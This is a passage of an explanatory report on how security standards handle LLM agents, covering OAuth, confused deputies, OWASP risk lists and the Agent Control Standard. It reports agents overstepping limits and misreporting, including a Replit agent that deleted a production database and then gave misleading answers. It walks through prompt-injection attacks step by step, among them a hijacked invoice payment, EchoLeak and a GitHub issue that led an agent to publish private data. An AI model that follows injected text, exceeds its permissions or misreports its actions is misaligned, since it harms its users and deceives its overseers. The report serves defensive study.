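# Gaps in Existing Security Standards for LLM-Based Agents: Access Control, Security Context and Monitoring

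## What current security standards assume about who is acting

An AI agent is software that repeatedly uses a language model to choose the next step and carries it out by calling tools or other agents. A tool is an external function or service, such as a mail search or a payment interface. Companies use agents to sort mail, write software and handle money, which requires access to the systems that employees use. The standards that govern this access mostly predate agents and were written for people who log in and programs that do what their code prescribes.

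An agent is a program, but its next action depends on text it has just read. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how much existing identity standards would need to change for agents.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant agent to pay invoice 4471, for 1,200 euros, to a named supplier. The assistant finds the invoice in the employee's email and passes the payment to a payment agent, which calls the bank's interface.

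### How an agent acts

The language model inside an agent only produces output. It never runs anything itself, as Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*; other code does the running. For the invoice, the loop goes like this:

1. The assistant's code sends the model the employee's request, with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model returns a structured request, for example to search the mailbox for "invoice 4471".
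3. Ordinary code runs the search.
4. The code adds the result, the text of the supplier's mail, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model returns another request, and the loop repeats until it returns a final answer instead.

So a language model picks the function to call, and it picks on the basis of everything in the conversation, the supplier's mail included.

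The payment agent has its own loop. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to bring in a specialist agent like this one. In a handoff, the specialist takes control and answers the user directly. In the manager pattern, a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool and keeps control of the reply. The invoice errand fits the manager pattern, since the assistant reports back to the employee after the payment agent finishes. The choice of pattern determines who answers the user, but not whose authority the payment agent uses at the bank.

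### Authentication, authorization and audit

Authentication establishes who is calling, authorization decides what that caller may do, and audit keeps a record that can later be used to work out what happened and who was responsible. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that authentication already splits in two when the caller is an agent. The service has to recognise both the agent's software and the user, and capture what that user meant to delegate.

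Organisations write authorization rules in two main styles. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a job, so anyone with the role "accounts payable" may make payments. Attribute-based access control bases each decision on properties of the caller, the resource and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let accounts payable pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros on working days. Attributes can express much finer limits than roles. They could limit a payment to 1,200 euros to a particular supplier, but only if someone tells the system that the current task is to pay invoice 4471.

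### One OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a user or organisation grant software limited access without sharing a password. Without it, an application would need a person's password to get their data, and could then do anything that person can do until the password changes.

Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the standard in force, divides the work among four roles. The resource owner can grant access; here that is the employee, acting for the company. The client is the software that wants access, in this case the payment agent. An authorization server at the bank issues access tokens, digital credentials that a service accepts as proof that the caller has certain access. The resource server is the bank's payment interface. Suppose the employee connected the payment agent to the bank some weeks before the invoice arrived:

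1. The payment agent sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, with its own identifier, a return address and the scope it wants. A scope is a label that names a class of permitted actions, such as making payments.
2. The authorization server authenticates the employee and asks for approval.
3. If the employee agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.
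4. The agent presents the code to the authorization server and authenticates itself.
5. The server checks both and issues an access token, often with a refresh token that lets the agent fetch new access tokens later without asking the employee again.
6. The agent presents the access token to the payment interface, which validates it and carries out the request.

The employee's password never reaches the agent, and the bank can revoke this agent's access without affecting anything else. But OAuth lets each authorization server choose its own scope labels, which tend to be broad. If the bank's label is "payments", the token does not specify invoice 4471, the supplier or the 1,200 euros.

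In the simplest case, the token is a bearer token. Jones and Hardt (2012), in the bearer-token part of *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define this as a token that anyone who holds it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key. Extensions add stricter tokens that work only with a key the client holds.

### The caller's behaviour is fixed by its code

A conventional payment program reads the supplier's account number from a database and fills in a form. Testers can examine the code before release, and text in a supplier's email will not change what the program does. Access rules depend on this predictability. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of some eighty papers on agent security, describe the usual arrangement as a one-time entitlement check, in which the system authenticates the caller, assigns it a fixed set of privileges, and assumes it will follow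 its business logic.

The email about invoice 4471 might also say that the supplier has changed banks and ask for payment into a new account. If the model follows that request, the assistant has fallen to prompt injection, which is text that reaches a model as data or user input and that the model follows as an instruction against the wishes of the agent's owner. This is an old fraud that also fools accounts clerks. Unlike conventional software, however, the agent's loop puts the email into the same conversation as the employee's request, and the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from a document.

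*Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a 14-day exercise with six agents that had persistent memory and command-line access. Agents leaked social security numbers after a tester changed a single verb in a request, and they complied with people who had no authority over them.

Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that nobody can certify agents in advance, because no checker can tell for every agent whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. Someone could build an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and deletes the root directory if and only if that program halts. A perfect checker's verdict on this agent would reveal whether the program halts, which no general procedure can determine.

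If an agent can simulate any program, the argument holds, but it also holds for ordinary software, which engineers have secured for decades without predicting everything it might do. A gate can refuse a forbidden action even if nobody predicted the attempt. The mailbox example from Shi and colleagues is the better argument. An agent with permission to read mail can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links, and a gate that checks only the permission allows both.

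Keeping credentials away from the model removes only part of the danger. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), forbids giving the model access to an agent's credentials, so that injected text cannot make the model disclose them. But the payment agent's own code will still attach the token to whatever payment the model requests.

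Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

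A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it for another purpose. In Hardy's example, a user tricks a compiler into writing to a billing file. Hardy thought it hopeless to have the compiler check for forbidden file names, because its programmers could not foresee every sensitive file. The problem arose because the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, which the user did not have.

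The payment agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The company gives it the right to pay, but the account number comes from the mail, through the assistant. A grant that followed Hardy's approach would tie the right to the account by permitting a single payment of 1,200 euros to that account only. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites SEAgent, a framework that treats attacks among agents as a confused deputy problem and enforces privilege boundaries on the messages between them, instead of relying on instructions in each agent's prompt.

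### One credential means one actor

The bank's interface receives only one token, even though the employee, the assistant, the payment agent and perhaps the stranger who wrote the extra line contributed to the request. South warns that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions, which leaves nobody clearly accountable.

OAuth can do better. In a common token format, one field identifies the client and another identifies the user it acts for, and Kasselman and colleagues want services to use both. The bank could then identify both the payment agent and the employee. The assistant, which passed on the amount and the account number, appears in neither field, although an OAuth extension for exchanging tokens can record intermediaries. The bank would need the delegation chain, which is the sequence from the person who gave the task through every agent and tool that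 acted on it. *HDP* (2026), a proposal for cryptographic delegation records, attributes the weakness to the frameworks' origin, since engineers designed them for a human dealing with a system, not for a task that passes through several agents.

Workload identity, a verifiable identity given to running software rather than to a person, supplies part of what is needed. Under SPIFFE, a widely deployed scheme, each program has an identifier that is unique within its organisation's domain. The platform checks where and how the program is running, then issues it a short-lived credential. A service can then distinguish the payment agent from the assistant, and both from the employee. By contrast, SAML, a single sign-on standard, assumes a human at a browser, so *AI Identity* (2026) describes it as unfit for agents.

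*AI Identity* also notes that SPIFFE establishes identity but grants no permissions. The assistant in the errand example keeps the same workload identity after it reads the fraudulent email, so a correctly authenticated agent may be carrying out a stranger's instruction.

### Permissions can be settled in advance

The employee approved the bank connection before invoice 4471 existed, which OAuth allows by design. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026) explain in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, the draft successor to the 2012 standard, that the authorization server evaluates the access policy only when it creates a new token. From then on, the resource server need only validate the token. They contrast this with the traditional method, in which every resource server evaluated the policy on every call, so organisations had to keep policies synchronised across all their servers or consult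 a central server each time.

This saving has little downside for a service that prints photos, Hardt's 2012 example, because the service needs the same access each time. An agent's needs, however, depend on the task. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege, the rule that each caller gets only the access its work requires, when nobody can fully predict the work at deployment.

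If the company grants broad access, the payment agent can pay anyone. If it grants narrow access and has the agent ask for more at each step, the employee is overwhelmed with requests. South expects thousands of them as agents multiply, and expects people to approve them by reflex. *AI Identity* raises a similar objection to a protocol that asks the user for approval through a separate channel, such as a phone, arguing that the protocol cannot keep up with autonomous agents. This objection seems right for mailbox searches but is much less convincing for payments, where one prompt for 1,200 euros is hardly a burden.

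Software can do the routine checking instead. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for credentials issued just in time for one action and for separate authorization of every tool call. According to *Before the Tool Call*, autonomous agents have no standard mechanism that enforces such a check before an action runs. However, OAuth allows a bank to apply its own policy to each request. The bank could already put an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks requests according to policy, in front of its payment interface. Supplying that component with the facts about the task is harder.

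### Periodic review is fast enough

Managers commonly review lists of accounts at set intervals, and investigators turn to the logs after something has gone wrong. These practices suit staff whose duties change a few times a year, but an agent can finish the invoice errand in minutes. The sample token in Hardt's standard lasts 3,600 seconds, long enough for an agent to repeat its loop many times. There may also be far more accounts to review. *HDP* repeats an estimate by Strata, an identity company, that the average enterprise has about fifty non-human identities for every human one. Strata benefits from a high figure, but even a tenth of it would strain a manual review.

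A reviewer could not detect the fraud from the bank's log alone either. The log would show a valid token, the right scope and a well-formed payment of 1,200 euros, with only the account number wrong. The reviewer would need to compare the employee's instruction, the mail and the model's request. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their intent as well as their actions, in a form that nobody can alter without detection.

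The alternative is continuous monitoring, which means observing an agent's actions and risk signals as they occur and being able to change or withdraw its access immediately. Immediate withdrawal is difficult because some tokens contain all their authorization data, so a resource server can validate them without contacting the authorization server. Unless the resource server is notified that a token has been cancelled, it may keep accepting the token until it expires.

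### Three gaps, and three kinds of gap

The misdirected 1,200 euros can therefore leave the company because of a gap in permissions, since the token covers every payment rather than a single one. The gap may also be in security context, meaning the facts an access decision depends on: who asked, through which agents, for what task, under what limits and when. Or it may be in monitoring, if nobody notices the payment or can stop it in time. Any one of these controls might have prevented the loss if it had worked.

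Specialists disagree about how many new mechanisms this requires. South finds that existing OAuth works well within one organisation when the agent acts while the user waits, but may fall short across organisations, in long unattended tasks, or when one agent serves several people with different permissions. Kasselman and colleagues treat agents as workloads and criticise many projects for reinventing existing mechanisms, while *HDP* and *Before the Tool Call* propose new ones. The disagreement is easier to settle by taking each failure separately and asking what happened to the rule that would have prevented it.

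There may be no standard that states how to translate a task such as "pay invoice 4471" into a precise list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen before an agent requests access, but their draft doesn't cover it. Another possible gap concerns agents that serve a whole team, for which South finds no popular protocol.

A rule is uncombined if its parts are in separate standards that nobody has joined. For example, the bank's payment interface must combine workload identity to identify the calling program, OAuth to convey which user gave approval, and other specifications to carry warnings about revoked access.

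An unused rule is one that has been specified but not deployed. A bank has this gap if it accepts bearer tokens when key-bound tokens are available. Many companies that give agents credentials may have it too. An industry study cited in *Before the Tool Call* put adoption of purpose binding, which ties access to a stated purpose, at 37 per cent across industries.

Who has to act depends on whether a rule is missing, uncombined or unused. Standards bodies must write missing rules, which can take years. Uncombined rules need a profile, a document that specifies how existing standards fit together. Unused rules are a job for the vendors and companies that run the systems. An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and a successor document had replaced it by September 2026. But an Internet-Draft is valid for six months at most and anyone may ignore it, so standards combined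 only in a draft are still uncombined for the bank.

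## OWASP's risk lists for language model applications and agents

OWASP publishes two lists that cover nearly every step of the invoice fraud but don't specify which payments a company's bank connection should block. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on securing software. It is best known for its Top 10 lists, which rank the dangers developers should deal with first. One of the two covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), and the other, which is newer, covers agents.

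### How OWASP ranks the risks

Both lists come from OWASP's GenAI Security Project and rest mainly on the judgement of people who attack and defend such systems. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with input to the agent list, which was then evaluated by a review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Many contributors work for firms that sell protection for agents, and OWASP (2026) lists some of these firms as project sponsors. These contributors know the attacks first-hand, but they also benefit when buyers worry, so a check on their votes is useful.

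The LLM list got such a check in its 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) released on 3 August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the document at length, the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Press reports give either figure as the number of incidents behind the ranking. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that the project built classifiers to read them.

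The expert vote counts for 75 per cent of the ranking and the incidents for 25 per cent, because the project did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes of hundreds of practitioners.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model act against the developer's intentions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The application exposes confidential data |
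| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its work needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Outside models, data or components carry flaws or malicious changes |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Attackers corrupt the data that shapes a model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Cheap requests trigger expensive computation |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False but credible output leads to a bad decision or action |
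| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Material meant only for the model reaches outsiders |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Attackers exploit the searchable stores from which a model retrieves text |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Another program uses the model's output without checking it |

Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection hard, so few clean exploits reach a public database. This argument is convenient, since it could excuse a low count for any risk that voters already feared. Averaging the two rankings would not have kept prompt injection on top either. It ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, which gives an average of 3.5, while sensitive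 information disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents agreed, would score about 2. Either the calculation considers how far ahead each risk was, or the project adjusted for teams' defences against injection.

A stronger reason to rank prompt injection first, and one that doesn't depend on counting, is that every defence lowers an attack's chance of success without bringing it to zero. Wilson recalls that prompt injection once seemed comparable to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the data separately. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a security company, points out that language models have no equivalent safeguard, because instructions and data share one channel.

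Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. It ranks near the top based on incidents but near the bottom in the vote, the widest gap on the list. Invicti suggests that many teams still think of misinformation as a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window. In its example, a developer's AI assistant invents a critical vulnerability and files a ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

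### Why excessive agency rose

Excessive agency rose three places because both the votes and the incidents supported a higher ranking. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permission to call other services were the norm. A fooled agent can do more harm than a fooled chatbot because it can delete a file or send money as well as give a bad answer.

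The 2025 version of the entry, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, illustrates the problem with an assistant that summarises incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but its developer has chosen a mail extension that can also send them. A malicious email then gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Three changes could each prevent this:

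- The developer could use an extension that has no function for sending mail, which removes the excess functionality.
- The assistant could connect through OAuth with a read-only scope, which removes the excess permission.
- The user could have to review each message and press "send", which removes the excess autonomy.

The assistant in the invoice task is harder to restrict. It has to read mail and pass on a payment, so the company cannot remove either function. Read-only access to the mailbox would not limit the bank connection. Only the last remedy, human approval, applies directly, and it would work only if the employee approving the payment noticed the changed account number.

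Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize, whom ReversingLabs also quotes, is sceptical of the high rank because an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. Maccherone agrees in principle with OWASP's advice to limit the damage a fooled model can do, but worries that security teams will respond by adding more gates. Maccherone argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new on every run, and would instead focus on quick feedback so that the system adapts after a failure. This argument has some merit for an agent that writes code, where engineers can undo a bad change. It is much weaker for a bank transfer, because feedback arrives after the money has gone. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, offers a better answer for that case by pointing out that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is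 not.

### What hidden context exposure replaced

The 2025 list had an entry for leakage of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Hidden context exposure covers that prompt and everything else in the model's input that the user does not see, such as tool descriptions and policy text retrieved from company files. Leaked tool descriptions show an attacker which functions to target. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this material, so it is a poor place to store passwords and tokens.

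Hidden context also should not be the only control behind an authorization decision, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. Suppose the company writes "pay approved suppliers only" into the payment agent's system prompt. A fraudster who extracts that sentence learns to imitate an approved supplier, and the model may not follow the instruction in any case. An enforcement point at the payment interface would apply the same rule even if the fraudster knew its exact wording.

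### The list for agents

The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application. According to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, once the model has tools and memory and can take actions itself, OWASP puts the risk in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which came out in December 2025. That list's entries start with ASI, after the Agentic Security Initiative, which wrote them.

The agent list builds on the older one. PointGuard AI's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes cross-references from each agent entry to the 2025 LLM list. A cross-reference requires only that the risks be related, so the table below applies a stricter test, inheritance, which requires the agent entry to describe the same weakness with greater reach. The table relies on the definitions that Sotiropoulos (2026) gives for both lists in *Agentic Security*, and it uses the 2026 numbers for the LLM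 risks. The links are inferences from those definitions, except for the one between excessive agency and tool misuse, which Fidelis Security attributes to OWASP.

| Agent risk | LLM risk it inherits | What the agent entry adds |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | LLM01 Prompt injection | Injected text redirects a whole plan |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | LLM03 Excessive agency; LLM01 Prompt injection | The agent uses permitted tools in harmful ways |
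| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | LLM03 Excessive agency; LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Credentials and roles pass from one agent to another |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | LLM04 Supply chain | The agent loads tools, prompts and other agents while it runs |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | LLM10 Improper output handling; LLM01 Prompt injection | The agent writes code or commands and runs them itself |
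| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | LLM05 Data and model poisoning; LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | False content in memory steers later tasks without any retraining |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | No close ancestor | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | No close ancestor, though LLM07 Misinformation can start one | A fault spreads through agents that act on each other's output |
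| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | LLM07 Misinformation | A person approves a harmful action on the agent's advice |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | No close ancestor | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

Unbounded consumption and hidden context exposure have no direct counterpart among the agent risks. The omission of unbounded consumption is surprising. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into hundreds of operations, as the agent calls other services and retries failed steps. The 2026 LLM list's entry on unbounded consumption partly makes up for the omission by referring to the agent list and calling for spending caps and for circuit breakers that halt an agent when its consumption becomes abnormal.

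### From prompt injection to goal hijack

In a chatbot without tools, an injected line in an email can spoil the summary that the user reads, and the damage ends there unless the user acts on it. Sotiropoulos shows what changes when the assistant can also send mail, using a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant:

1. An attacker sends the company an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments.
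2. An employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread.
3. Copilot reads the hidden instruction along with everything else in the thread.
4. Its task changes from summarising the thread to compiling old emails and sending them out of the company.

Copilot does all this with the employee's own permissions, and the employee never has to click on anything in the attacker's message.

Attackers use prompt injection to hijack an agent's goal. Defenders can make injection less likely by filtering incoming text, but to detect a hijack they have to compare the agent's next action with the task it received. This comparison works well for EchoLeak, because a user who asks for a summary doesn't expect the agent to send old attachments outside the company.

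The invoice fraud is much harder to catch this way because it differs from the legitimate payment only in the account number. Sotiropoulos recommends signed goals, which would let the payment agent verify what the employee asked for. But the employee asked for a payment to a named supplier without mentioning an account, so the signature would be valid for both the legitimate payment and the fraudulent one. The check also needs the supplier's account number from a source that the email cannot alter.

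The hijack can also continue after the task ends. If the assistant saves the fraudster's account number in its memory, it will send the supplier's next payment there without another malicious email. OWASP lists this separately as memory poisoning. Sotiropoulos's example is an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text affected answers weeks later.

### From excessive agency to tool misuse and privilege abuse

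The agent list splits the broad category of excessive agency into narrower ones. One is tool misuse, in which an agent does harm with its own tools while acting within its permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that an attacker tricks into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider.

Sotiropoulos describes a more elaborate case, in which a tool accepts requests in ordinary language, such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker supplies text that makes valid records count as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the summary and the affected data outside the company. The agent had permission to delete old items and to send mail, so checking each call separately would have allowed both.

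Privilege abuse involves authority that the agent should never have had. In Sotiropoulos's example, a programming assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent with few privileges of its own. An attacker sends the second agent a crafted request, and the agent acts as a confused deputy, using the token to make a private project public.

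The same accident could happen in the invoice errand. A company might separate the assistant from the payment agent so that the assistant, which reads mail from strangers, cannot move money. If the payment agent includes its bank token in the confirmation it returns, the assistant can make payments even though no one changed its permissions.

These two failures need different controls. The assistant could not use a token tied to a key that only the payment agent holds, but the payment agent could still use it to pay the wrong account. A limit of one payment to one account would stop the misdirected transfer, whichever agent attempted it. Sotiropoulos recommends tokens bound to a workflow and continuous authorization throughout the task.

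TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) defines OWASP's principle of "least agency" as the minimum autonomy an agent needs for safe, bounded tasks. The principle is broader than least privilege because it limits what an agent may decide alone as well as what it can reach. A payment agent with a limit of 1,200 euros might still have too much agency if it can choose the account without asking anyone.

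### Risks that appear only with several agents

The LLM list has no close equivalent to insecure communication between agents because a single model inside an application has no other agent to communicate with. In Sotiropoulos's scenario, an attacker copies the description a legitimate agent uses to announce itself and registers a fake agent under it. Other agents accept the fake agent and send it instructions meant for the real one, so the attacker can read or change those instructions.

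Computer networks have faced forged and replayed messages for decades, though, and the recommended defences are old. Each side proves its identity and signs what it sends. The rules for this part of the risk already exist, and developers of agent systems have to use them. But a signature doesn't show whether a message makes sense, and a misled assistant would sign a fraudulent request correctly. In its definition, OWASP therefore also asks for semantic validation, which checks the meaning of a message and is much harder to standardise.

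Cascading failures can happen without an attacker. Sotiropoulos imagines a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents treat its alert as authoritative and start isolating machines and shutting down services, so the organisation disables its own network. Each agent may have acted within its permissions. The 2026 misinformation entry has since come closer to covering this risk, because it now includes model output that triggers tools and coordinates other agents, but it still focuses more on the first false statement than on how agents amplify it.

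"Rogue agents" is the least clearly defined of the new entries. It groups agents that an attacker has compromised with agents that go wrong on their own, and its remedies overlap with those for goal hijack. The example is an agent on Replit, a programming platform, that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

The evidence for the ten agent risks is uneven. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say that none of the risks is theoretical, and they name cases for six, including an attack through GitHub under the supply chain entry. They name none for insecure communication or cascading failures. Both risks are plausible, but their inclusion rests more on expert judgement than on recorded losses.

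### Why a ranking is not a control standard

A Top 10 list helps a company decide where to look first, but a control standard has to set testable requirements, so that an auditor and a developer can settle a disagreement by examining the system.

To address excessive agency, OWASP advises minimising an agent's tools, their functions and their permissions. One company might follow this advice by limiting its payment agent to approved suppliers and 5,000 euros per transfer. Another might issue a new permission for every invoice, limited to one account and the exact amount. Both could truthfully say they had minimised permissions, and the list sets no threshold that an auditor could use to fail either.

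Some of the advice is closer to a testable rule. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* calls for complete mediation, which means checking every request to a downstream system against security policy instead of letting the model decide whether the request is allowed. A tester could look for a way around the check, but the entry does not specify what the policy should contain or what information the check needs. For secure coding, it refers developers to OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard, which gives testers requirements to verify.

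The 2026 LLM list also has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including catalogues of attack techniques and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The appendix saves compliance teams much searching, but it is only as useful as the controls it leads to. Many of those controls, like the ones in NIST's catalogue, were first written for conventional systems.

### The Agent Control Standard

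In September 2026 OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard (ACS) as a donation. *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a common way for agent platforms to expose hooks, which are points in an agent's operation where outside software can step in and apply a policy. The standard would address a gap that *Before the Tool Call* had pointed out, the lack of a standard check before an agent acts. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated ACS, is separate.

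The standard existed before it came to OWASP. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, dates version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* names Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros as the standard's coordinators. Both work at Zenity, which sells security for agents, and Lambros also co-leads the LLM Top 10. The specification is open source, and according to Business Wire no single company owns or controls it, so Zenity's competitors can implement it too.

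According to CIO Influence, a hook fires when an agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to execution, stores a memory, runs code or calls another agent. The platform pauses the action while a policy evaluates it and returns allow, deny or modify. In the invoice errand, a hook would fire before the payment agent called the bank. A policy that compared the account number with the company's supplier register could deny the payment or substitute the account on file.

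The ACS project's README, *Agent Control Standard*, also requires that investigators be able to trace any action back to the reasoning behind it and the original task, even across several agents. It calls for an up-to-date inventory of each agent's models, tools and software versions, so that a security team can find every agent that uses a compromised component. For both, ACS builds on formats that companies already use for logs and software inventories.

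This makes part of OWASP's advice testable, because an auditor can check whether a platform fires the hook before every tool call and whether a denied call stays blocked. ACS does not supply the policy, so someone at the company still has to write the rule about supplier accounts and connect a reliable register. The hooks are also part of the agent's platform, so the bank needs its own check to stop a thief who copies the bank token and uses it from another computer.

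ACS is also at an early stage. According to a published copy of the README, version 0.1 is a public preview consisting of definitions, schemas and requirements. A sample guardian, the component that returns the verdicts, is planned for version 1. Support for "deny" and "modify" in the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and in Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other, is not planned until version 3. On that schedule, a company that wanted to block the misdirected payment now would have to build much of the enforcement itself.

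## The GitHub attack demonstration: permissions too coarse for the task

Some attacks use only permitted calls, so an enforcement point that blocks forbidden calls does not stop them. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates such an attack on GitHub. Text that a stranger could post in a public software project led an agent to publish information from its user's private projects. The agent's access token was valid for both the public project and the private ones.

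### How the demonstration worked

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which the owner can make public or private. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, or propose a change through a pull request that everyone can read. GitHub's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server offers these functions to agents as tools.

The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, prepared an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal material. They connected it to Claude Desktop, which ran Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus model. The attack then took five steps:

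1. The attacker files an issue on the game's repository. It suggests that the author deserves more recognition and asks for details from the author's other repositories.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues.
3. The agent fetches the issues, and the attacker's text enters the conversation.
4. The agent follows the text and reads the private repositories.
5. The agent opens a pull request on the public repository that contains what it found.

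The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. These were demonstration repositories, so no outsider lost anything. Invariant Labs published the record of a successful run and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner found no flaw in the server's code and said GitHub could not solve the problem with server patches alone. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private data because the server works on the user's own account.

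### Each call passed its access check

| Call | What the access check asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues on the public repository | May this user read them? | Yes, anyone may |
| Read files in the private repositories | May this user read them? | Yes, the user owns them |
| Open a pull request on the public repository | May this user write there? | Yes |

The user could have made all three calls by hand without breaking any rule. Together, the agent's calls were a violation because they moved private content to a public place at a stranger's request. The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

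In a blog post that shares the disclosure's title, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the developer Simon Willison calls the combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The attack fails if any of the three is absent. An ordinary access check cannot detect the combination. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares such a check to a gate that allows or denies access to each resource but does not control what happens to the information afterwards.

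Invariant Labs proposed a rule that does take earlier calls into account, under which an agent may access only one repository per session. An enforcement point records which repository the agent used first and blocks any call that names another. In the demonstration, this would have stopped the agent before it read the first private file. The rule is easy to enforce because it needs only the arguments of earlier calls, but it also blocks a developer who wants an agent to update two projects that depend on each other. It also would not stop an agent that read a malicious issue in a single private repository and emailed the repository's contents to a stranger.

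### What GitHub changed afterwards

In August, GitHub (2025) began inspecting tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common route for stolen credentials. The demonstration's pull request would probably still have passed, because the salary it exposed is not a credential.

In December, GitHub (2025) made the server remove invisible characters and hidden markup from issues and pull requests by default. This filter would not have changed the demonstration's issue, which was in plain, visible English. GitHub also added an optional lockdown mode, which withholds from the agent any public content written by people who cannot change the repository directly. Lockdown would have stopped the attack, but it also prevents the agent from reading outsiders' bug reports, which are largely why public projects accept issues.

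Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a bug in lockdown mode in which the server stored one user's access information and applied it to another, so untrusted text could get through.

Other changes reduce the number of tools an agent has. A developer can now load two tools by name instead of loading the groups that contain them, which would have added 27 tools. Since January, GitHub has also hidden tools that an older type of token does not permit (GitHub, 2026).

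When the researchers ran their attack, GitHub already offered a stronger control in its fine-grained tokens, which let an owner choose the repositories a token covers. A token for the Pac-Man repository alone would have kept the private ones out of reach whatever instructions the issue contained, but the user in the scenario had not restricted the token this way. Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are often too rigid for agents. A user who limited every token this tightly would need a new one whenever the task moved to another project.

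### Four levels of permission

Access control can be fine-grained at four levels:

| Level | "Look at the open issues" | "Pay invoice 4471" |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Use GitHub | Use the bank |
| Type of action | Read issues | Make payments |
| Particular resource | The Pac-Man repository | The company account that pays suppliers |
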